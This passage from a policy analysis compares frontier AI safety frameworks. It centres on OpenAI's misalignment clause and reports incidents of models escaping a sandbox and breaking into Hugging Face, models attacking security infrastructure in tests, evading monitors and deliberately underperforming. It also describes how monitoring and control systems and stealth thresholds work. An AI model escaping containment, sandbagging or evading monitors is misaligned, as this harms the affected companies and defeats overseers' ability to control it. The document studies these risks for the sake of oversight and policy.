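Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards because it had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. He told Nolan that the model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI did not address his question in the statement that Nolan quoted.

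His argument uses OpenAI's own reading of the clause. OpenAI was treating Sol as High in cyber, and the models had reportedly worked for days without direction on something very close to a cyberattack, which is the framework's example of long-range autonomy. One could object that a break-in at one company does far less harm than a High threat model describes. But OpenAI had published no finding that Sol lacked autonomy, because it had dropped that part of its system card two weeks before the disclosure.

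OpenAI's best defence is that a test is not a deployment. In November, OpenAI distinguished research, in which it trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, from internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work. The July test would count as research under these definitions, so the clause about large-scale internal deployment would not have covered it. This defence would be awkward, because a clause about models escaping OpenAI's controls would then not apply to the clearest case of a model doing so. The defence also would not cover any large-scale use of Sol in employees' ordinary work.

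OpenAI had relevant safeguards in July, but not where it needed them. It said in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and on frontier reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. The monitoring did not cover every use of a model with tools. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. When evaluators remove a model's refusals so they can measure its full ability, they depend much more on containment and monitoring.

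A replay of the incident suggests that OpenAI's expanded monitoring system would have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI expanded the system after learning how the attack had gone, so the replay is an easier test than catching a new kind of attack. Still, that much warning would have given staff ample time to stop the test.

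### Astra, from suspicion to a rating

A different model prompted OpenAI's own Critical decision. The table shows what the company found and what it stopped while testing and releasing Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Finding or decision | Work on hold | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cyber | Internal Astra activities that do not meet new security requirements | Astra activities that meet them |
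| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in RL training of models intended for deployment | The largest planned RL run and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 28 August | New requirements are in place for the largest run | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run, which restarts |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparation for release |
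| 3 September | Rollout begins | Access to the most advanced cyber functions, except for a small group of testers | General use with stronger safeguards |

On 7 August, OpenAI relied on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. It promised that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test Astra, and that it would recommend security controls to outside testers running the riskier evaluations. A White House official confirmed to Axios that the company had also told the US government it would delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

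By September the evidence was stronger. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this version, and during the test it found and used two flaws that were still unknown. In expert-led tests, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and took full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

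Full control of an operating system is the kind of severe result that Johnston thought the threshold might require. But a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have applied the threshold cautiously. That makes it harder to guess how the company had judged the July models. A strict reading would have helped to keep them below Critical, but it might have kept Astra below it too.

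### What the Critical standard contained

OpenAI could lift the halt once it had specified a Critical standard. Its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe much of what such a standard would need, though they don't include a document with that name.

The requirements for research environments are the most specific. OpenAI now isolates programs that run model-written code, and separates risky work from the internet so that a break-in at one service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also reduced standing privileges and began using its own models to test these barriers continuously. The strictest controls apply to Astra and all other cyber-related work.

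OpenAI's monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that the model has violated a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

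The September announcement required safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting Astra to attack hardened systems. To address harm by the model itself, it required a "very high standard for alignment" and a second layer of protection that could quickly detect and contain dangerous actions, both during development and after release. These aims are reasonable, but an auditor could not tell from them how many successful jailbreaks or misaligned actions would be too many.

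OpenAI's alignment tests have the same problem. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July break-in and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol, running without production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had refused one of its actions. These results are evidence of improvement, but OpenAI built the tests around a failure it already knew about. It did not say in the announcement what rate above zero would have stopped it from releasing Astra.

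OpenAI had therefore specified much of a Critical standard for security and monitoring by 1 September, but had published only general aims for misuse and alignment. It may have had stricter internal versions. It announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk for release, but the framework already used that phrase for High models, so the announcement does not show how much more OpenAI required of a Critical model.

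### Whether the pauses were the promised halt

Read literally, the framework required more than OpenAI did. If OpenAI had to treat a suspected Critical model as Critical, it should have stopped all further development until it had written the standard. But some Astra training and evaluation continued after 7 August, and OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, intended for future versions of Astra, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

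OpenAI was still writing parts of the standard while some development continued. It was defining requirements in the weeks after 7 August, and it held back the largest run until it had established "higher bars" for the safety and security of that run's environment. OpenAI could reply that by 7 August it had set stronger security requirements and stopped whatever did not meet them. On this view, the halt ended almost as soon as it began, because OpenAI had already specified the standard, or at least the part relevant to development.

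The two-week training pause is weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. OpenAI described it in the past tense on 18 August, so if it had ended by then, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. In September the company described the pause as following the Hugging Face break-in. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connected it to the framework's promise to pause at Critical. The article also said OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, although the company had said only that it might be. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The break-in, the suspicion about Astra and a general tightening of standards all seem to have contributed.

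Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI had also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It assessed the affected work case by case before allowing it to resume, and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. A complete halt could have delayed that research too, which is a good argument for a narrower one.

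OpenAI followed the purpose of the halt more closely than its wording. It kept the riskiest work on hold until it had stronger protections, even though this was a considerable sacrifice. But outsiders could not check whether the protections were sufficient, because OpenAI itself decided the standard, when it had met it, and which activities could continue in the meantime.

A later incident led to a much broader stop. On 20 September a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, as Business Today reported. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

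This was closer to a literal halt than anything OpenAI did when it suspected or confirmed that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI was responding to an escape, not a new rating. Although the Critical threshold contributed to real restrictions in August, OpenAI's widest stops in 2026 came after its models had done things that the framework's capability thresholds are supposed to anticipate.

### Safety cases before training

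On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI proposed a different kind of requirement, that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this would be a full safety case, argued from evidence. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

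The proposal would move the decision earlier and simplify the trigger. Under the cyber row, OpenAI first has to decide whether a model is High, whether its internal use is large-scale and, on the company's reading, whether the model has long-range autonomy. Under the proposal, OpenAI would only have to know that it was about to continue a frontier RL run. A team could no longer skip the argument about misalignment on the grounds that nobody had shown the model was autonomous.

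The quality of the argument would still depend on who had to accept it. A team that wants to continue its own training run may leave unfavorable evidence out of its safety case, and it is hard to write a safety case about abilities that will appear only during the run. The reviewer therefore needs the power to stop a run when new evidence contradicts the case.

By November OpenAI had put part of the idea into practice. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every workload in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The software that runs a model requests permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and if Control Room fails, frontier research models stop until it works again.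 Linking safety cases to a system that can stop a model is an improvement, because a written safety case cannot do that alone.

On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to check the evidence. Their first assessments will cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. A six-person Apollo team will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether demanding tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

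These questions are much closer to the misalignment clause than a terminal benchmark score is. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo also needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence to publish what it learns from talking to employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

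### The revised framework

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026 but does not appear to have published the revised version by mid-November. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Between 7 October and 9 November, its *Safety* page listed a change to its rules for model behaviour, new system cards and the launch of Control Room, but no revised framework. The day after the August announcement, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the bigger test as whether the next version would make the emergency safeguards permanent.

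The wording on autonomy, internal deployment and Critical safeguards therefore hasn't changed. The April 2025 text still has the "in conjunction with" clause that OpenAI promised in February to make more explicit. It also still requires a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, although OpenAI has since released a Critical model.

OpenAI has changed its practices more than the text of its framework. In its account of 18 November, it described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and required a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These rules apply whether or not anyone has shown that a model has long-range autonomy. If OpenAI added them to the framework, the dispute over the clause would matter much less. For now,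 they are described in a blog post, and OpenAI can change a blog post more easily than the framework, which has a formal amendment process.

The thresholds may also change. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that when Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits for the industry at the end of November, they suggested that the requirements for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Such a rule could stop a developer whose safeguards were falling behind, even if its model had not yet demonstrated any particular kind of attack.

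OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that figures for perplexity, the proposal's preferred measure for setting the limits, are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. InfoCom also reported that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them with internal code, and that the proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced.

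## How other developers write conditions that combine capabilities

OpenAI tied its misalignment safeguards to cyber skill and, by its own interpretation, to long-range autonomy as well. Other developers have had to decide which abilities make a model dangerous to the company that built it. Some chose the ability to do AI research, others chose the ability to avoid detection, and a few specified in advance what happens when tests are inconclusive.

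Most thresholds are simpler than this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and all twelve describe safeguards for deployment. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and a typical threshold describes what a model would let a person do in one of those areas. According to METR's table, only five companies (Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) list misalignment, loss of control, autonomy or self-replication as a separate danger. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all revised their policies since then.

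### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and until February 2026 its capability thresholds determined which level a model needed. Most models needed only ASL-2. A model that reached certain thresholds needed ASL-3, which had one standard for security and another for deployment. A model reached the CBRN-3 threshold, for example, if it could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

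Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, allowed the company to release a model under ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that the lower level was safe enough, and a doubtful result counted against using it. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had not established that the model had reached CBRN-3, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI made its first precautionary rating two months later, for ChatGPT agent. The two decisions were similar, except that Anthropic's policy already put the burden of proof on the company.

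Anthropic had also weakened the ASL-3 security standard just before first applying it. In its public changelog, Anthropic (2026) records that version 2.2 no longer required the standard to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The timing raises the same suspicion as OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex. But Anthropic amended the text and published the change before the launch, so critics could object to the new standard without arguing about what the old one meant.

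### A misalignment case tied to research

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's clause applied once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

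Anthropic's requirement did not depend on cyber skill. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation and set no threshold for it. OpenAI had done the opposite, putting misalignment safeguards in its cyber row and none in its self-improvement row. Anthropic's choice makes a second condition about autonomy largely unnecessary, because a model that can replace a remote researcher must already be able to work for long periods with little help. But a model could be excellent at breaking into computers and never trigger the requirement because it is poor at research.

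The threshold was also hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

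OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex five days earlier. Both companies had weak evidence about whether a model had the ability that would trigger a misalignment case. Anthropic wrote a case without settling the question, much as OpenAI would have had to do under the always-report reading. This was a better response to the uncertainty, but Anthropic's promise was not part of the policy. Whether a model "clearly" exceeds Opus 4.5 is also no easier to measure than long-range autonomy.

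### When thresholds become recommendations

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. The new version lists the thresholds in a table headed "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and describes them as capabilities that "would call for heightened mitigations" if the industry as a whole is to keep catastrophic risks low. They are much weaker triggers than the thresholds in version 2.2, which determined what Anthropic had to do. The company can now agree that a model has crossed a threshold and still argue that the full response depends on what other developers do.

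Anthropic's firmer commitments are now about reporting. It publishes roadmaps of its safety goals and Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how this changes the analysis, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary of version 3. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. No one has to decide whether a model is autonomous before Anthropic writes about misalignment. But Anthropic can report a serious risk without being obliged to do anything specific about it.

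Version 3 also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, so a pause now depends on Anthropic's lead as well as on the danger of the model. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Any company can already do that, whereas the old pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to decide.

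### Three thresholds and two clarifications

Version 3 sets one threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic first applied them to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Section 2 of an online guide to the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1 because it gave "specific, actionable information" that might save even experts a good deal of time. Anthropic still considered catastrophic risk low, but this conclusion took some judgment because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the tests.

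In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold, which had described a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policies, the threshold now requires a model that can functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. If a model saved a well-funded team of biologists a year of work on a new agent, but the team still needed a leading virologist for the hardest steps, the model would plausibly have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it seems more substantial than that.

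The AI research threshold is the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, so doubling every researcher's productivity may not be enough to cross the threshold. If experiments still have to wait for the same computers, progress may speed up by only 50%. Specifying a fixed period is good drafting, like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biology row.

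In both cases, Anthropic chose an interpretation under which a model meets the condition later, as OpenAI did with its own clause. But Anthropic changed the policy itself and published a comparison with the old text, whereas OpenAI explained its interpretation in a system card and left its framework unchanged. Earlier, in October 2024, Anthropic had reported that it replaced its autonomy test even though the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, and said it would try to clarify ambiguities proactively.

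Anthropic often bases its risk arguments for newer models on comparisons with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, starts from the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 also showed no new worrying alignment properties, so the earlier judgment largely carries over. This approach is efficient, and reasonable when two models are alike, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over too. A comparison of overall capability could also miss a model that is slightly weaker in general but better at one dangerous thing, such as hiding what it does.

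Under version 3, Anthropic assesses cyber risks and autonomy risks separately. It therefore avoids OpenAI's problem of a safeguard that applies only when a model has both capabilities, but it has also not committed to a particular safeguard for such a model.

### Stealth and awareness in one threshold

The clearest combined condition in any of these policies is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. The framework relies mainly on Critical Capability Levels, each of which is the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs to cause a particular severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One of these covers misalignment and requires two abilities:

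- Situational awareness: the model can discover and use relevant details of the setting in which it runs.
- Stealth: the model can get around basic oversight mechanisms.

A model reaches the level when it has enough of both capabilities that, without further protections, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The threshold therefore includes the rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI applied the same "cannot rule out" standard to GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber rating but not to autonomy. Google could not drop the standard here without departing from its own text.

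Google first took this approach in version 2.0. When announcing that version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it wanted to detect when a model gains a "baseline instrumental reasoning ability" that would let it undermine human control. Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps, such as avoiding a monitor, would help to achieve a goal. Version 3.0 had two instrumental reasoning levels, both marked as illustrative. Level 1 had almost the same wording as the present threshold. A model reached level 2 if Google could not detect or rule out the danger even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including the scratchpads where it reasons.

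Under version 3.1, when a model reaches level 1, Google periodically assesses the misalignment risk, including the risk from what employees use the model for. If the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. But version 3.1 has no equivalent of level 2, so it no longer describes when that monitoring stops being enough. This is a loss, because OpenAI's tests of Astra, in which the model sometimes evaded monitors when told to, suggest that developers may need such a level fairly soon.

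Google can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. Google has to assess the model before it can use this argument, and evidence of good behaviour belongs in that assessment. But a model reaches this level partly by being good at working out what situation it is in, so it may be able to tell a test from real work. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a less capable model.

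Google treats misuse separately. Its cyber threshold describes a model that helps people with high-impact attacks, and the resulting deployment safeguards apply only when outsiders get access. If a model is very good at hacking but stays inside Google, the cyber threshold requires only stronger protection for its weights. The stealth threshold covers the risk that the model might attack Google's own systems, and hacking skill would count there as one way to get around oversight.

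Google's rule for internal use now depends on what a model does instead of how widely employees use it. According to METR's excerpts, the version 3.0 internal rule for models that speed up AI research applied to "large scale internal deployments", a phrase as vague as OpenAI's. Version 3.1 refers to "high-risk" internal deployments and gives two examples, building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. A few copies of a model working on the monitoring software would count, but presumably not thousands answering routine HR questions.

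"Enough" awareness and "basic" oversight are still matters of opinion, and Google publishes no score for either. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the new levels but observed that the policy relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That reliance matters most for a threshold that is met when the company's own staff cannot rule something out.

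### Danger joined to the lack of a remedy

Meta's original 2025 policy combined a capability with a judgment about safeguards. A model met the capability condition if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the company could not mitigate the risk.

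The first part was hard to satisfy. A model that made an attack much easier would still not uniquely enable it if some other tool helped just as much. Meta's early tests also checked whether "all of these enabling capabilities are present", according to the passage that the technology site Wccftech quoted. A model that lacked even one of these capabilities would not have gone on to the next round of tests.

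Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced that policy. A model is now high-risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. This is a much lower threshold, so more models will meet it. Meta also relaxed the required response, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for the high tier and from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for the critical tier.

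The old phrase remains in the critical tier. A model reaches that tier if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one "and that risk cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". Meta's table puts both conditions in one long sentence, so a reader could think the words about mitigation apply to both. On the next page, Meta states the conditions separately and attaches those words only to the second. OpenAI could have prevented most of the argument over its own table by including a similar paragraph.

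The second route is odd because Meta says that it rates a model's risk before mitigation, yet here the rating depends on whether mitigation is possible. The same model can be rated high or critical depending on how optimistic Meta's staff are about a safeguard. Meta may deploy a critical model only after reducing its risk to moderate, which by definition it could not do under the original plan. The rule makes sense if it forces a change of plan, for instance from publishing the weights to offering the model only through Meta's own products. Meta also moves a model up a tier if the risk is new and Meta cannot estimate how likely or severe it is, because it treats such a risk as impossible to mitigate.

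### Meta's tests for loss of control

The 2026 framework has a new section on loss of control, with tests in two stages. In the first, Meta checks for fairly simple abilities, and one is enough to send a model to the second stage:

- It consistently completes software tasks that would take a professional two or more hours.
- It can change its performance on safety and capability tests when testers try to bring this out.
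- It can do a main task and a competing side task together, with little loss of performance.

In the second stage, a model must meet all the conditions. To show that it could defeat monitoring, it has to identify the monitoring system, get around or disable it, and consistently avoid detection. But Meta counts the last condition as met if it cannot rule out that ability "with reasonable confidence". A model that meets these conditions gets a high or critical rating, which requires safeguards before deployment. Meta counts use by its own staff as deployment.

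This arrangement suits a danger that requires several abilities. The first stage uses a loose test, so a model isn't overlooked because one skill is missing or hard to measure. The second is strict enough that Meta won't have to apply safeguards to every competent coding model. The two-hour task also gives Meta a way to measure autonomy, which OpenAI's framework lacks. The task is easy for a 2026 model, but that is acceptable because passing it only leads to more tests.

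Meta also publishes example limits for a model's tendencies. A model that reaches the first-stage abilities should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. Outsiders can check figures like these, which OpenAI does not offer. The limits may not be strict enough, since a model could apparently misbehave in nearly half of the second test's scenarios and still pass. Meta describes the figures as illustrative and open to revision.

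In its cyber tests, Meta provisionally rates a model high if it solves at least 75% of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. Meta does not deploy such a model until harder tests are complete.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the company's evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark, its first model under the new framework, lacks the autonomy needed to pose loss-of-control risks. OpenAI made a weaker claim about GPT-5.3-Codex, reporting only an absence of evidence. Meta's claim is also easier to prove wrong, which is a point in its favour.

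### Autonomy at Microsoft, Amazon and Magic

Microsoft treats autonomy as a separate danger with its own tiers. In the text that METR quotes, a model is High in "Advanced Autonomy" if it can do general tasks worth several days of human labour and also "appropriately correct for complex error conditions". It also qualifies if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as human experts. The first route requires two abilities, which is sensible because a model that cannot recover from its mistakes will rarely finish several days of work. Microsoft applies stronger security measures when a model is rated High on any one tracked capability, so it does not have to find cyber skill and autonomy together before it acts.

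Amazon combines conditions within a single area. Its cyber threshold requires that a model help a moderately skilled person both discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The combination in its AI research threshold is less common. The model must be able to fully automate the development of frontier models, and those models must themselves pose a severe risk, for example by speeding up work on weapons, so Amazon would have to judge the danger of models that nobody has built yet.

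Magic, a company that builds coding models, describes a model that could commit cybercrime to keep itself running and use the proceeds to copy itself. This description covers the hacking that OpenAI's definition of replication leaves out.

### The frameworks compared

The table compares OpenAI's clause with the policies that address misalignment most directly. It includes two versions of Anthropic's policy because they work very differently.

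| Framework | What triggers misalignment safeguards | Is autonomy a separate condition? | Measure of autonomy | If the result is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High cyber rating and large-scale internal use, plus autonomy on OpenAI's reading | Yes, on OpenAI's reading | None, only proxies | No rule; OpenAI applied no safeguards without evidence of autonomy |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work | No, it is part of the research threshold | The work of an entry-level researcher | Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough from the threshold |
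| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | No single trigger; Risk Reports cover all deployed models | Assessed as a separate risk | For AI research only: two years of progress in one | Part of an overall judgment of risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Situational awareness together with stealth | No | None published | The threshold is met if Google cannot rule out the danger |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | High or critical rating for loss of control | It is one of several ways into the second stage | Software tasks of two or more hours | Meta assumes that the model can evade detection |

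GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much the choice of condition matters. OpenAI read its own framework as requiring no misalignment safeguards for the model. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the model's skill at hacking would have been irrelevant, and the test would have been whether it could replace a junior researcher. Google would have had to ask whether it could rule out that the model knew enough about its surroundings and was stealthy enough to undermine human control. Apollo's finding that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose would have made that harder to rule out.

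Meta's rules would probably have been the most demanding. A model that hunted for bugs for tens of hours would very likely have passed the two-hour test, and deliberate underperformance might have met another of the first-stage conditions. Meta would then have had to test whether the model could defeat its monitors. If the tests showed that the model could recognise and bypass the monitors, but not whether it could do so unnoticed, Meta would have needed safeguards before its own employees used the model.

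## What a two-part condition does to a trigger, and how to write one that works

Google DeepMind and Meta also make some protections depend on two or more abilities, so having two parts doesn't by itself make OpenAI's clause faulty. But a combined trigger behaves differently from one based on a single ability, and a drafter can work out most of the differences before any model reaches the trigger.

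Let C stand for a High cyber rating and A for long-range autonomy. If the rating alone is enough to require misalignment safeguards, the trigger is C. On OpenAI's reading, the trigger is C AND A.

### Why a developer might want both

Frameworks such as OpenAI's consist largely of if-then commitments, which require a developer to have mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X. Transformer credits METR, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the UK government, among others, with pioneering the idea. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks "without unnecessarily slowing" new technology. Safeguards against a harm that a model can't cause slow development unnecessarily.

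Safety engineers use fault trees to trace an accident back to its possible causes. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one would be enough, and with an AND gate if all must occur together. Suppose a model can disable OpenAI's monitoring only if it is skilled at hacking (C) and can also follow a plan for days (A). C and A then belong under an AND gate. If half of all new models have C, and one in five of those also has A, only one new model in ten could disable the monitoring. A trigger based on C alone would also impose safeguards on the four in ten that have C but not A.

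*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers map the paths from capabilities to harm in this way before they set capability thresholds. It observes that companies seem to focus on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too restrictive.

Needless safeguards can be expensive. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to compute costs, according to Constantin. In its framework, OpenAI also tells the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

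A trigger that fires too easily also tempts people to rate models lower. If a High cyber rating always brought burdensome restrictions on internal use, a team that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to argue that its model was not High. If the team won, the model would lose its misuse safeguards too. Koessler and colleagues similarly worry that limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. With a two-part trigger, the team can accept the cyber rating and argue only about autonomy. But autonomy is the capability OpenAI is least able to measure, so a convenient rating there is the hardest to disprove.

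### What imperfect tests do to the combination

The fault tree describes what a model can do, but a developer has only test results. Suppose that the cyber tests catch 90% of models that have C and wrongly flag 20% of those that don't. The autonomy tests are less sensitive. They catch 60% of models that have A and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. If the errors are independent, the chance that both tests flag a model is the product of the two rates:

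| What the model really has | Chance that C fires | Chance that C AND A fires |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | 90% | 54% |
| Cyber skill only | 90% | 9% |
| Autonomy only | 20% | 12% |
| Neither | 20% | 2% |

The combined trigger misses 46% of the models that could do the harm, compared with 10% for C alone. But it produces far fewer false alarms, where a model gets safeguards it doesn't need. Among models with neither ability, the false alarm rate falls from 20% to 2%. The more important drop is among models that are skilled at hacking but lack autonomy, where the rate falls from 90% to 9%.

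Errors in real tests are seldom independent. Poor scaffolding or deliberate underperformance by the model could hide both abilities. A model trained on the answers to both tests could look better than it is on both. For a model with both abilities, correlation has little effect on the detection rate, which must lie between 50%, if the tests never miss the same model, and 60%, if the autonomy tests also miss every model that the cyber tests miss. For a model with neither ability, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, which is five times the rate if errors were independent.

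Shared errors therefore raise the average detection rate slightly, because the misses overlap. But the average doesn't show which models both tests miss. These may include models that hide their abilities, which are the ones that most need misalignment safeguards.

The weaker test also limits what a developer can gain by improving the stronger one. Perfect cyber tests would raise detection only from 54% to 60%, whereas autonomy tests that caught 90% of autonomous models would raise it to 81%. A developer could also run two independent autonomy tests and count a model as autonomous if either flags it. Detection would rise to about 76%, but false alarms on models with only cyber skill would nearly double, from 9% to 17%.

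OpenAI's C is already a combination, since a model must pass three tests before the company treats it as High. If each test independently caught 90% of the models it should, C would catch 73% and C AND A would catch only 44%.

### How much detection a developer needs

Whether the combined trigger is worth its extra misses depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 100 of 1,000 models that really are High in cyber are also autonomous, using C instead of C AND A would protect against 36 more of the autonomous models and put needless safeguards on 729 more of the others. That is about twenty needless cases for each additional dangerous model caught, so the simpler trigger is better if missing a dangerous model is more than twenty times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one. If only 10 of the 1,000 were autonomous, the ratio would be about 220.

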